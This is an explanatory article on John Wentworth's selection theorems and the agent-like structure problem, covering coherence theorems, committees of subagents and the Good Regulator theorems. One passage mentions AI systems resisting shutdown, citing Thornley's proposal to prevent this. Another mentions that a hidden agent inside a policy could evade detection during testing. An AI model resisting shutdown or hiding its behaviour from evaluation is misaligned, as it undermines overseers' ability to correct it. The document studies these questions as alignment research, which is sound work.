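# John Wentworth's selection theorems and the agent-like structure problem

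## What the question asks: agent-like behaviour and agent-like structure

The agent-like structure problem is an open question in the theory of AI safety. The question is whether a system that reliably brings about particular outcomes has to contain the parts of an agent: a model of the world, a search for plans, and a goal. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), named the problem in 2022. Wentworth hoped to settle it with a "selection theorem", a mathematical result about the kinds of agents that evolution, machine-learning training or markets tend to produce.

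The bacterium *E. coli* swims up a gradient of dissolved sugar, and it is natural to describe the cell as having a goal and some picture of its surroundings. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth pointed out that the existing models of the cell are simple dynamical systems with an occasional feedback loop. These models offer no way to work back from the low-level dynamics to a goal or a world model.

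Agent-like behaviour is the robust steering of distant parts of the world into a small set of possible states. Agent-like structure means having separable internal parts that act as a world model, a search process and a goal. Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, the sorting algorithms quicksort and bubblesort return identical lists but work in quite different ways. *Behavior versus structure*, a page by the research group Dovetail, uses this example to explain why structure matters for safety. An AI system's internal structure determines what it will do on every input, including inputs that nobody has tested. Its behaviour on some inputs may not carry over to others, but a system with a planner inside would keep planning in situations its developers never saw.

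Agent-like structure is not sufficient for agent-like behaviour, as Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the discussion under Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). A general-purpose modelling and planning program, running on an ordinary computer and connected to real sensors and motors, would be far too slow to do anything interesting. The open question is whether agent-like structure is necessary, which Flint allowed it might be.

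Either answer would be useful. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* explains that if the claim is mostly true, a developer who knows only how well a system performs could put a lower bound on how agent-like its internal structure is. If the claim is false, some systems perform reliably across many environments without an agent-like structure, and developers could build those instead.

### Garrabrant's question and Kwa's prize

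In August 2019, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked in a short post whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He did not think the question was well specified. The task was to find definitions of the vague terms that would make the implication true, useful and faithful to the original idea, and he mostly expected that there were none. For example, defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the implication true by definition, and therefore not useful.

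In Garrabrant's longer version, if a program shows agent-like behaviour, there must be some agent-like architecture in the program itself, its causal history, or the process that brought it to someone's attention.

In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a narrower result. It would start from Wentworth's premise that a system pushes distant parts of the world into a small share of the states they could have been in, and conclude that the system very likely has an internal world model and search process. The probability would approach 1 as the model grows or the optimisation gets stronger. To win the money, someone had to state the theorem precisely and prove it in full before Wentworth did. Kwa promised proportional rewards for partial work and planned to reduce the bounty to zero over about twelve months.

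Other people then asked Wentworth to judge prizes of this kind. In his September 2022 post, he tried to explain the problem well enough that he would be willing to do so, and much of the post describes ways he expected people to solve the wrong problem. His version has no clause about causal history and requires the world model and the search process to be inside the system.

### Steering, search and world models

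Wentworth's usual picture is a graphical model, a large network of variables with links to show which ones directly influence which. Some of the variables make up the system and the others are its environment. To say what "far-away" means, Wentworth uses Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is the set of variables through which all information between a part and the rest of a system passes. Write *A* for the part, *B* for the blanket and *C* for everything else. Someone who already knows *B* learns nothing more about *C* by looking at *A*:

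P(*A*, *C* | *B*) = P(*A* | *B*) · P(*C* | *B*)

Blankets can nest. For example, a person who writes a letter affects a reader in another city only through the letter, and the letter affects the reader only through what they see on opening it. The more blankets lie between a system and a variable, the further away the variable is. Steering means that far-away variables end up in a small part of the range they could have occupied.

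Kwa's premise left out the word "robustly". Wentworth had always intended it and noticed the omission only after publishing, when a reader named Thane raised the point. Thane's reasoning also gives a reason to expect the claim to hold. A thermostat can keep a room at a set temperature with no model of anything because the disturbances it faces are mild and familiar. If a hostile civilisation were trying to cool the room, the thermostat would have to predict unfamiliar kinds of attack and offset them in advance to hold that temperature. It is hard to see how it could do so without something that works as a world model and something that works out responses.

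On the structural side, a search process takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It can find the plan by any method. Wentworth warns against equating search with brute-force search, which lists possible actions and checks the consequences of each. The search process must interact with everything else only through the goal it receives and the plan it returns, which together form its Markov blanket. This requirement makes "has a search process" a claim about structure.

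The world model must also sit behind a blanket, but Wentworth is less sure what should pass through it. Observations go in and probably update the model's state. The search process can query the model, though Wentworth calls the form of those queries "a wide-open question". The goal probably contains pointers into the model, since a goal about diamonds has to refer to whatever in the model stands for diamonds. The blankets need only hold statistically. For example, a cosmic ray that flips a bit in someone's memory crosses the boundary but carries no useful information.

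### What would count as an answer

Wentworth does not accept behavioural equivalence as an answer. Two systems are behaviourally equivalent when they produce the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever happens inside them. He therefore rules out the standard coherence theorems, which show that certain strategies can be described as maximising expected utility, and the Good Regulator theorem, an older result about controllers and models.

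He also rejects proofs that assume too simple a world. An environment with no hidden state, where the agent sees everything relevant at each step, "would not cut it". A state machine with fewer than exponentially many states is also too simple. The framework must be able to describe the everyday world, and to describe neural networks and organisms without an exponential blow-up, but it may ignore quantum mechanics.

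A proof can use any framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to rule out all such frameworks, including those with realistic features such as a finite speed for information. Wentworth expected people to attempt a disproof by modelling the system and its environment as arbitrary computer programs and applying Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide non-trivial questions about the behaviour of arbitrary programs. This would not change his mind, because real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. A similar argument "proves" that learning is impossible by considering a broad enough class of functions, yet people learn. Wentworth's model for a sufficiently general disproof is Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel stated it for one system of arithmetic, but his proof carries over to any other that is expressive enough.

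This does make the claim hard to refute, partly as a matter of logic. The claim is in effect that the theorem holds in at least one realistic framework, so finding one would prove it, but it could still be true if the theorem failed in any particular framework. A physical counterexample might not refute it either. Flint asked whether one real system that steers far-away parts of the world with no world model and no planning would be enough. Wentworth replied that it could be, in principle, but that on seeing the example he might well decide that the problem description had missed something. He accepts that a judge would have to decide with hindsight whether an added condition is too restrictive.

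On those terms the claim works more as a guide to research than as a hypothesis that one observation could refute. But every condition added to save the theorem reduces the number of real systems it would cover. Others have been more open to a disproof. Kwa's bounty also covered one, if it came with a proof of a well-motivated weaker statement. Alex Altair, who later led a team on the problem, wrote in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) that a disproof would be "equally exciting".

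### Hard cases

The oldest test case is the giant lookup table, which pairs every possible sequence of observations with an action. It can copy the behaviour of any agent but contains no model and no search. Garrabrant did not count it as a direct counterexample, because the only way to find such a table might be to use an agent-like architecture to look for it. That argument doesn't work for Wentworth's version, which requires the structure to be inside the system. His version instead excludes the table through two other conditions, selection and robust steering. The number of rows grows exponentially with time, so a selection process is very unlikely to arrive at a table when much shorter programs do the same job. Any finite table also runs out of rows when the environment changes, so it does not steer robustly.

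Requiring robustness also excludes the Sphex wasp, which responds to a given stimulus the same way every time. A commenter raised this example with Garrabrant and asked whether the agent might be the wasp together with its evolutionary history. Garrabrant was inclined to say yes and wanted a definition of architecture broad enough to include evolution. He added that evolution alone might never produce much more than Sphex-like behaviour.

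Flint gave several more cases in the discussion of Wentworth's post. A nuclear bomb reliably changes distant objects, but it scatters them into a vast number of arrangements, so it fails the condition that the final states be few. A pathogen that leaves a whole population coughing does push people into a narrow set of states, but it fails on robustness because immune systems adapt and people invent vaccines. An automated computer exploit fails the same way once someone patches the flaw. Another commenter's example, a black hole, is harder to exclude because it robustly draws matter into a small region yet has nothing inside that resembles a plan. One proposal from the discussion would exclude it by adding a condition that is not in Wentworth's statement, that the system's actions must depend on the situation it starts from.

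Natural selection is the hardest case, and none of the stated conditions clearly excludes it. A species that spreads across a continent and remakes each habitat it enters is steering distant parts of the world, and it adapts when conditions change. No separate part of this process takes in a goal and returns a plan, though one could say that the genomes hold a model of the environment and that selection is a very short-sighted planner. Either natural selection is a counterexample, or the definitions have to be so broad that "world model" covers any store of information about the world. With definitions that broad, the theorem would be little help in deciding what to look for inside a neural network.

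### Flint's planner without a stored world model

Flint also gave a recipe for building counterexamples. Take an agent that first forms a world model and then plans with it, and suppose that both stages work by gradient descent, which improves a candidate through many small adjustments. Flint's replacement starts from any initial plan and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a number of possible world models at random.
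2. Score each one by how well it meets the modelling objective, which for the original agent measured how good a model was.
3. Adjust the plan slightly to do better in each of the sampled worlds, giving more weight to the worlds with higher scores.

Only the plan carries over from one round to the next. The program never holds a current best model, or a probability distribution over models. Flint argued from known convergence results that the program should still arrive at the same plan as an agent that worked out the full distribution first. Someone with only the machine code would find it very hard to tell which part was modelling and which was planning.

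One reader objected that scoring the models is still modelling, and is still separate from planning. That seems right, and a defender of Wentworth could try to draw a Markov blanket around the sampling and scoring steps. But Wentworth's world model is a data structure with a state that observations update, and Flint's program contains nothing like that. Another commenter asked whether the parts must be separate in space, as stored objects, or only in time, as stages of a computation. What Flint's example shows depends on the answer, which the 2022 statement does not settle.

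Flint conceded that the replacement will generally need more computation. Each round draws its models afresh, and most of them will fit the evidence badly. His conclusion that not all of the best agents can be neatly separated into modelling and planning therefore holds only if "best" ignores running time. He said his argument would be answered by a proof that the most computationally efficient version must keep the two apart.

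Flint later gave an example that suggests the same thing. A computer sends out simple robots each day, keeps the designs that gathered the most of some resource, and sends out more like them. No part of this system is clearly a world model. To speed it up, its engineers train a model to predict how each design will perform, then search for designs with high predicted performance. The faster system has an obvious world model and an obvious search process. Flint still suspected that this is one of several good architectures, and that human engineers happen to have settled on it.

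### The formalisation by Altair's team

In early 2024 Altair led six people in a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, to formulate the problem mathematically. They did not reach a theorem, but Altair published a framework for one that April.

In this framework, an environment and a policy take turns. "Policy" is Altair's neutral word for anything that may or may not be an agent. The environment sends the policy an observation, the policy updates its memory and sends back an action, and the environment changes. The team would run every policy in a large class of environments and give each policy a single score for its performance across all of them. The class has to be varied, because a rule that nobody would call an agent can succeed in a narrow one. For example, "keep to the left wall" would succeed every time if the class held only mazes without loops.

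Next comes the selection. Discard every policy whose score falls short of the ideal by more than some margin ε. Lookup tables survive this filter, so discard as well every policy whose description is longer than some limit ℓ. The limit cannot go below the length of an ideal agent, or nothing that performs well would be left. The theorem Altair wanted would supply a function *f* such that every remaining policy π, after running for time *t*, satisfies

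*S*(π) ≥ *f*(*t*, ε, ℓ)

where *S* is the degree of agent structure, close to zero for a lookup table and highest for an ideal agent. A function that is always zero satisfies this trivially. The hope is for one that climbs towards the maximum as the running time grows, the margin shrinks and the length limit tightens. Someone could then take a network's size, running time and performance and read off the least amount of agent structure it must have.

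Altair acknowledged that this was "still not a conjecture". The most important term, *S*, is undefined, as is the notion of structure on which it depends. The performance measure and the class of environments are also open. Altair allowed that some policies might reach perfect performance in the limit without agent structure. Flint's planner looks like a candidate, because its program is short but slow, and the filter limits a program's length, not its running time. The method also has a safety gap. Altair told a reader that it would miss an agent hidden inside a policy if that agent did nothing to affect performance during the test.

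### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Altair went on to lead Dovetail with Alfred Harwood, a member of the 2024 team. A grant from Britain's Advanced Research + Invention Agency, announced in *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship*, paid for more researchers. The group still describes the problem as a "pre-formal conjecture", and its published results deal with smaller pieces of it.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), a post from a fellowship that Altair ran, calculates a minimum length for lookup tables. A table that reproduces a program's results on *N* tested inputs must store *N* inputs and *N* outputs. Even with the best possible compression, it needs at least 2*N* × *H* bits, where *H* is the entropy of the entries, a measure of how varied they are. If all the entries differ, this comes to 2*N* log₂(2*N*). A program of 10,000 bits that gives 502 correct answers of this kind therefore cannot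 be a lookup table, though it might still be computing some other function that happens to agree on those inputs. Readers objected that most real programs mix calculation with tables, and the bound excludes only pure tables. The post describes the result as a "very weak" selection theorem, which is fair, but it does draw a conclusion about structure from behaviour and a limit on length. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* also describes the fellowship's original results as small.

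The most developed result so far concerns how much the optimal policy reveals about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers a world with *n* states and *m* available actions in each. The agent always sees which state it is in, so a policy is a choice of one action per state, and there are *m*ⁿ policies. An observer starts by treating every possible way that actions could lead from state to state as equally likely, then learns which policy earns the most reward. The paper proves that this gives the observer exactly *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment, for any reward that is not the same in every state.

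The proof divides the space of possible environments according to which policy is best in each. Nearly every environment has exactly one best policy. If one policy is best in an environment, swapping the effects of its actions with those of a second policy, wherever the two choose differently, gives an environment where the second is best. The swap preserves volume, so each policy is best in an equal share of the space. With *n* states and *m* actions, learning which policy is best therefore cuts the possible environments to 1/*m*ⁿ of the space. For ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits of information.

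The theorem would not satisfy Wentworth, because it assumes an environment with no hidden state and concerns the information in a policy, not how a system produces its actions. Harwood and colleagues say they make no claim about the form of an internal world model. A lookup table with one row per state would carry the same *n* log *m* bits as a planner that chose the same actions.

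## What a selection theorem is, and how coherence theorems compare

Wentworth had announced a wider program a year before he wrote up the agent-like structure problem. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), posted that September on the forum LessWrong, he asked what the "type signature" of an agent is. Programmers use this term for a statement of what kind of data a function takes in and what kind it returns. Wentworth uses it for an agent's components, how they connect, and how they relate to the physical system. He splits the question into three:

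- Representation: what are the agent's high-level parts, and what data structure can stand for each? Theorists usually represent a goal as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and beliefs as a probability distribution.
- Interfaces: what passes between the parts, and between the agent and its environment?
- Embedding: how does this abstract description relate to the cells or computer code that the agent is made of?

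A selection theorem is a result about which type signatures a selection process will favour in a broad class of environments. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), an introduction to the idea, also counts it as selection when a researcher keeps some agent designs and scraps others. A theorem can assume some parts of the signature and derive the rest. It need not mention selection if it describes a property of the best designs. Wentworth expected many narrow selection theorems, which might later merge into a few "Fundamental Theorems of Agency".

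Wentworth hoped above all that the theorems would clarify human values. Attempts to infer people's values from their behaviour tend to stall for lack of assumptions, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of values and mistakes. Evolution produced human beings, so a theorem about what evolution favours could provide better assumptions. His other main hope was that selection theorems would show which training pressures create agents inside a system whose developers never intended one, and how such agents are structured internally. He wrote at the time that "we don't even understand what kind-of-thing we're supposed to look for".

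Charlie Steiner, a commenter, asked what was wrong with choosing whichever model of human beliefs suits the purpose. Wentworth answered that someone may want a single best estimate from a probability distribution, but if the distribution has two peaks, any single estimate will mislead. The system being described limits which descriptions will work, and selection theorems are meant to find those limits.

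### What coherence theorems assume and derive

Coherence theorems are Wentworth's first example of existing selection theorems. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every respect the agent cares about and better in at least one. A coherence theorem shows that any strategy that no other strategy dominates can be described as maximising expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

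The simplest case is circular preferences. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay a cent for each swap. If they start with A, then after three swaps they hold A again and are three cents poorer. They would have been better off refusing every swap. Theorists call such a series of trades a money pump.

The type signature in coherence theorems represents the agent as a utility function and a probability distribution, which both take the outcomes of bets as inputs. The agent uses Bayes' rule to update the distribution on observations, and takes whichever bet has the highest expected utility. The embedding is the weak part. These theorems connect the utility function to the physical system only through behavioural equivalence, so they don't specify the internal mechanism.

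Coherence theorems also need assumptions that real agents may not meet. The agent must interact with its environment only through the specified bets, and it is unclear what counts as a bet for a bacterium. Losses must usually be measurable in something like money. And the agent must have no internal state that changes its preferences, so that its current choices do not depend on its past.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had argued in an earlier essay that coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behaviour, and he made the point again in a comment on Wentworth's post. Coherence alone is too easy to satisfy. Any system, even a rock, maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which the system does exactly what it does, and 0 to every other history. Shah proposes adding an assumption, such as that there is a resource the agent does not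 value for its own sake. If the agent wants money only for what it buys, paying three cents to return to the starting point is a real loss, and the theorem rules out some behaviour.

Wentworth agreed that the existing theorems have "major problems in their implicit assumptions", but still thought they could distinguish a bacterium from a rock. In the discussion under his October follow-up, *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), he compared them to the way traders use the prices of options on a share to calculate what probability the market gives to each future share price. An observer can similarly use a coherence theorem to infer an agent's probabilities from the trade-offs it accepts. With suitable bets, the observer could then test the claim that *E. coli* approximately maximises expected utility.

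### From domination to selection

A proof that one strategy dominates another implies that the worse one will disappear only if we also make assumptions about the selection process. The better strategy must be among the available variants, and the process must be able to find it. The situations that expose the weakness must also come up often enough, and what the agent loses in them must matter for its survival. Evolution will not remove circular preferences from an animal that never meets anyone offering to trade, or from one that loses only a trivial amount by trading all the way around the circle.

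Wentworth accepts this form of argument for humans. If evolution favours undominated strategies, and undominated strategies maximise expected utility, then evolution should favour people who maximise expected utility. But people do not have utility functions. Wentworth blames the assumptions of the current theorems, which are too strong to fit humans, and expects better assumptions to give a conclusion that does fit.

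The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, is the clearest case in which the theorem itself describes selection. A gambler makes a long series of independent bets and can stake any share of their wealth on each. Suppose the bet pays even money and wins 60% of the time. If the gambler stakes a share *f* each time, the logarithm of their wealth grows on average by

*g*(*f*) = 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*)

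per bet. This is highest at *f* = 0.2. The table gives results for a gambler who starts with 1 unit of wealth.

| Share staked | Average log growth per bet | Expected wealth after 10 bets | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015 | 1.22 | 4.50 |
| 20% | 0.020 | 1.48 | 7.49 |
| 40% | −0.002 | 2.16 | 0.78 |
| 100% | minus infinity | 6.19 | 0 |

Staking everything gives the highest expected wealth, but only because of a tiny chance of an enormous win. The gambler survives ten bets only by winning all of them, which has probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. Of a thousand such gamblers, about six would be left, each with 1,024 units, and their combined wealth would exceed that of a thousand gamblers who staked 20%. After twenty bets, however, the chance that even one of them remains is below 4%. In the long run, gamblers who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth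 have the highest growth rate with probability 1.

This result predicts who will still be in the market. It doesn't imply that anyone ought to care about the logarithm of their wealth. It also shows that real selection may reveal little about structure, because a gambler who stakes a fifth of their money out of habit does exactly as well as one who calculates that a fifth is optimal.

### Markets and committees

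Financial markets are the standard example of a system that nobody can reliably pump for money. Wentworth found that coherence theorems did not fit them, which led him to write *Why Subagents?* (2019). Economists already knew that a market does not in general have a utility function, a result they call the nonexistence of a representative agent.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob trade in a market and own 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms between them. Alice's utility from *p* peppers and *m* mushrooms is 2 log *p* + log *m*, and Bob's is log *p* + 2 log *m*. An outsider offers the market 100 peppers for 50 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, the market accepts, because she gains more utility from doubling her peppers than she loses from halving her mushrooms. If Bob owns nearly everything, the market refuses. The total holdings and the offer are the same in both cases, so no utility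 function over the totals can account for both decisions. The decision depends on how wealth is distributed between Alice and Bob, an internal state that a coherence theorem leaves out.

Traders will not spontaneously hand their wealth to one another, so the market has no preference between two distributions of wealth and stays with the one it has. Wentworth calls such preferences incomplete and models them as a committee whose decisions must be unanimous. In his example, a committee of two is choosing a pizza. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. They will add either topping to a plain pizza, but they will not swap one topping for the other. No series of trades can money-pump this committee, because it never accepts a trade that makes either member worse off.

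In general, if preferences over a finite set of options do not run in a circle, they match those of some committee of utility maximisers that prefers one option to another exactly when every member does. The smallest such committee has as many members as the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example. Wentworth proved this only for outcomes that are certain, and conjectured the version with probabilities.

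Wentworth suspected that people are committees of this kind, since human choices also depend heavily on history. In his October 2021 post, he was still surprised by how well the idea matched human values. He thought moral insights often feel like a trade that leaves each subagent better off. But the theorem supports the committee view only as a description of behaviour, and does not show that a brain contains separate parts with different goals.

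### Thornley's objection

If incomplete preferences are safe from money pumps, it is unclear why avoiding dominated strategies should lead to a single utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley made this point in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argued that none of the theorems usually cited shows that every agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.

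The best known coherence theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, derives expected utility from four axioms about preferences and does not mention dominated strategies. Savage's theorem is of the same type. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses but constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.

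Thornley distinguishes indifference from what he calls a preferential gap. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so completeness needs its own argument.

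The usual argument for completeness is a money pump. The agent can take A, or go on to a choice between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. It has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two, so it might pass up A and then pick A−, a dominated result. Thornley answers that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it passed up A, it must then take B. Suppose the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from the later choices. Then the policy never requires it to act against a preference, and no money pump for completeness can work on it.

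Shah replied that a coherence theorem is easy to supply, and he proved in the comments that if no cycle of swaps can extract money from an agent, its preferences cannot run in a circle. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences, which is much weaker than showing that the agent maximizes expected utility. Shah accepted that no theorem meets Thornley's definition, though he found the definition odd. He thought the objection to completeness repeated his own earlier point that no coherence argument shows an agent must have preferences at all. By the end they agreed about the mathematics but not about whether other writers had made a serious mistake.

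If Thornley is right, agents with incomplete preferences can survive selection against exploitable agents. He later proposed training AI systems to have such preferences so that they would not resist shutdown.

### "Why Not Subagents?"

The case against Wentworth's committees is that they turn down good deals. Suppose a committee has two members. One deal is worth +3 to the first member and −1 to the second, and another deal reverses these values. Each deal harms one member, so the committee vetoes both and gains nothing. Had it accepted both, each member would have gained 2. A single agent that maximised the sum of the two utilities would accept each deal, because each adds 2 to the total.

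Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, put this argument to Wentworth after a public debate about markets and wrote it up as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). Soares argued that competent members would find a way to get the extra value, through side payments if necessary. Even without side payments, they could do so when only one of the deals will arrive. If a coin toss decides which one, members who agree beforehand to accept either can each expect to gain (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

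In the dialogue, Wentworth calls this "something of an update". Three months later, he and his research partner David Lorell published *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which develops the argument against his earlier view. Members who can make binding agreements in advance have a reason to fill in the committee's missing preferences. A committee that has filled in all of them behaves like a single expected utility maximiser.

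Utilities have no common unit, so adding the members' utilities requires a choice of weighting. Multiplying all of one member's utilities by ten changes none of that member's choices but changes which deals increase the total. In the example, both deals increase the total under any weighting that counts one member's utility between a third and three times as heavily as the other's, so the members still have to agree on a weighting. Soares granted that the utility functions alone do not determine it and suggested that the members' views about fairness would. An agreement also covers only the deals that the members foresee. Neither member has a reason to give up a veto over a deal that brings that member a loss and no prospect of a later gain.

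Wentworth still thought the committee described existing systems. The pancreas and the thalamus, he said, are not going to start trading energy at their own prices. He wanted to learn what human values are, so he needed a theory of how people work, even if ideal agents would work differently. The two positions are compatible, because selection should favour complete preferences where the parts of a system can make and keep agreements, and may leave vetoes in place where they cannot. Which case applies to a trained neural network is an empirical question that neither argument settles.

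### How the program fared

Early reviews were favourable. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, called the research program one of the most useful directions in the foundations of alignment because it applies directly to machine-learning systems. A LessWrong user called DragonGod compared it to complexity theory, which shows, for example, that any method that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items needs on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons in the worst case, whatever the code or hardware. A selection theorem might similarly give guarantees about AI systems that hold however engineers build them.

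DragonGod objected that "agent" is too narrow a category. The basic versions of large language models, trained only to predict text, are powerful without fitting the traditional picture of an agent. Describing a pocket calculator as an agent does not help anyone predict what it will do. DragonGod proposed theorems about "artifacts", meaning anything that an optimisation process produces. Some would derive an artifact's properties from the objective it was optimised for, and others would infer the objective from the artifact.

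The program can accommodate part of this criticism, since Wentworth's questions include whether a system has well-defined goals or a world model at all. The criticism applies more strongly to the coherence theorems, which start from an agent with preferences. In his October post, Wentworth had already moved away from them as a model for future work. He called for theorems about internal structure and proposed reaching them by studying designs that still perform well after small changes to their parameters or environment.

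Few such theorems followed at first. About two years after the original post, Thomas Kwa, who had offered the 2022 prize, commented under it that he had not seen much research on selection theorems since, and that "maybe it's too hard for where the field is right now." He still valued the post for its lesson that any argument from coherence should ultimately be an argument about selection.

Wentworth's own priorities had changed by then. In *The Plan* (December 2021), he proposed to resolve the basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that learns human values and optimises for them. A year later, in the discussion of *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he wrote that it is an empirical question which targets an AI's internal language can naturally express, and that the choice of target should depend on the answer. He thought that before asking whether a system maximises utility, one has to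 ask "utility over what variables?"

That question leads to natural abstraction, the idea that many different systems trained or evolved in the same environment come to use the same internal concepts. *The Plan − 2023 Version* describes this as his main focus of the past few years. The plan by then was to find a good target among an AI's concepts and "retarget the search", which means replacing the goal of the AI's search process with that target. This would work only on an AI that has a search process with a replaceable goal, so the plan still depends on a favourable answer to the agent-like structure problem.

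The main subject of *The Plan − 2025 Update* is still natural abstraction. One of its two lines of research is a search for general laws about how patterns in the environment get "burned in" to trained or evolved systems. Such a law would be a selection theorem, although the update does not mention selection theorems. Wentworth describes this line as wide open and less well understood than the other, which studies the physical systems themselves.

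Other researchers have taken up the original program. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, cites Wentworth's work. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) uses the term "selection theorems" for results about the internal information an agent needs to perform well.

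## World models: Wentworth's regulator theorem and Google DeepMind's causal results

Researchers have proved more about world models than about any other part of agent-like structure. The oldest result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) announced a proof that anything that controls a system both simply and as well as possible must be a model of that system. They thought this meant that engineers had to model the systems they wanted to control, and that a successful brain must learn by modeling its environment.

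### The Good Regulator theorem

A regulator is a system that controls an outcome by choosing outputs based on information about another system. Conant and Ashby write *S* for the state of the controlled system, *R* for the regulator's output and *Z* for the outcome, which *S* and *R* jointly determine. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of *Z*, so that the outcome varies as little as possible. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same output for the same state, so *R* is a function of *S*.

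For the proof, suppose the regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would lower the entropy, so this regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore randomise only between outputs that lead to the same outcome, and Conant and Ashby dismiss that randomness as unnecessary complexity.

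A function of *S* need not contain any information about *S*. If one output gives the same outcome in every state, a regulator that always produces it is optimal and counts as a "model" of the system. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth wrote that the 1970 paper may have the "most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He also objected that the proof lets the regulator see *S* directly, so a regulator that merely copies its input would also count as a model.

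In Wentworth's first repair, the regulator receives only some data *X* about the state *S* and must maximise expected utility. If two values of *X* give the same posterior (the probability distribution over *S* given *X*), the same output is best for both. A regulator with no needless variation therefore acts as if it had calculated the posterior and discarded the data. He was unsure whether this also held for minimising entropy, where the best response to one observation depends on the responses to all the others. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), written during a fellowship with Altair, proves that it does. It also points out that all these versions establish only behavioural equivalence.

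### The Gooder Regulator theorem

Wentworth's main result, now known as the Gooder Regulator theorem, gives the regulator a memory:

1. Data *X* arrives, carrying information about the state *S*.
2. The regulator keeps a summary *M* and loses *X*.
3. Later information *Y* arrives and settles which task the regulator faces.
4. The regulator chooses *R* using only *M* and *Y*.

The theorem states that *M* corresponds one-to-one with the posterior P(*S* | *X*) under two conditions. *M* must hold as little information as possible while still allowing the best choice in every task, and the tasks must be varied enough that any two different posteriors lead to different best choices in at least one task.

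The proof has two cases. If two values of *X* give the same posterior, the same choices are best after either, so a minimal *M* does not distinguish them. If the posteriors differ, the best choices differ for some task, so *M* must distinguish the two values.

For example, suppose a coin is one of two kinds, equally likely beforehand. The first kind lands heads 80% of the time and the second 20%. The regulator sees two tosses and can then buy a ticket that pays 1 if the coin is the first kind. *Y* determines whether the ticket's price is 0.3 or 0.7. Buying is worthwhile when the posterior probability of the first kind is above the price.

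| Tosses | Posterior for the first kind | At a price of 0.3 | At a price of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 0.94 | Buy | Buy |
| One of each | 0.50 | Buy | Refuse |
| Two tails | 0.06 | Refuse | Refuse |

*M* doesn't need to record the order of the tosses, but it needs three values because each row requires a different plan. If *Y* always gives the lower price, the top two rows require the same plan and two values are enough. The full sequence of tosses has an entropy of 1.90 bits, compared with 1.58 bits for the three-valued summary and 0.92 bits for the two-valued one.

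The theorem determines what information the regulator keeps, but not how the regulator computes or uses it. In this example, a lookup table would satisfy the theorem. It could give each pair of tosses a label, *a*, *b* or *c*, and list a decision for each label and price. The table wouldn't contain the number 0.94 or apply Bayes' rule. To predict a third toss, something else would have to turn the label *a* into a 76% chance of heads.

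Unlike the earlier versions, Wentworth's theorem describes part of the regulator's internal structure. *M* is an internal variable, and the early data can affect the decision only through it, much as information passes through a Markov blanket. But Wentworth assumes this bottleneck rather than proving that a good regulator will have one. A regulator with memory to spare could store all its observations. The result would extend only to neural networks that come close to optimal choice and minimal memory, though one reader took the post as near-proof that networks trained on complex tasks will build and use models of their environments.

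Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently. These beliefs may be trivial. For example, an observer can interpret a doorstop as having one belief that never changes. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem (2000), the subject of a December 2025 post called *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, shows that a controller needs at least one bit of information about a system's state for each bit by which it reduces the system's entropy beyond what the best blind controller could.

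### Detecting agents by intervention

Researchers at Google DeepMind began instead by asking how to recognise an agent by experiment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

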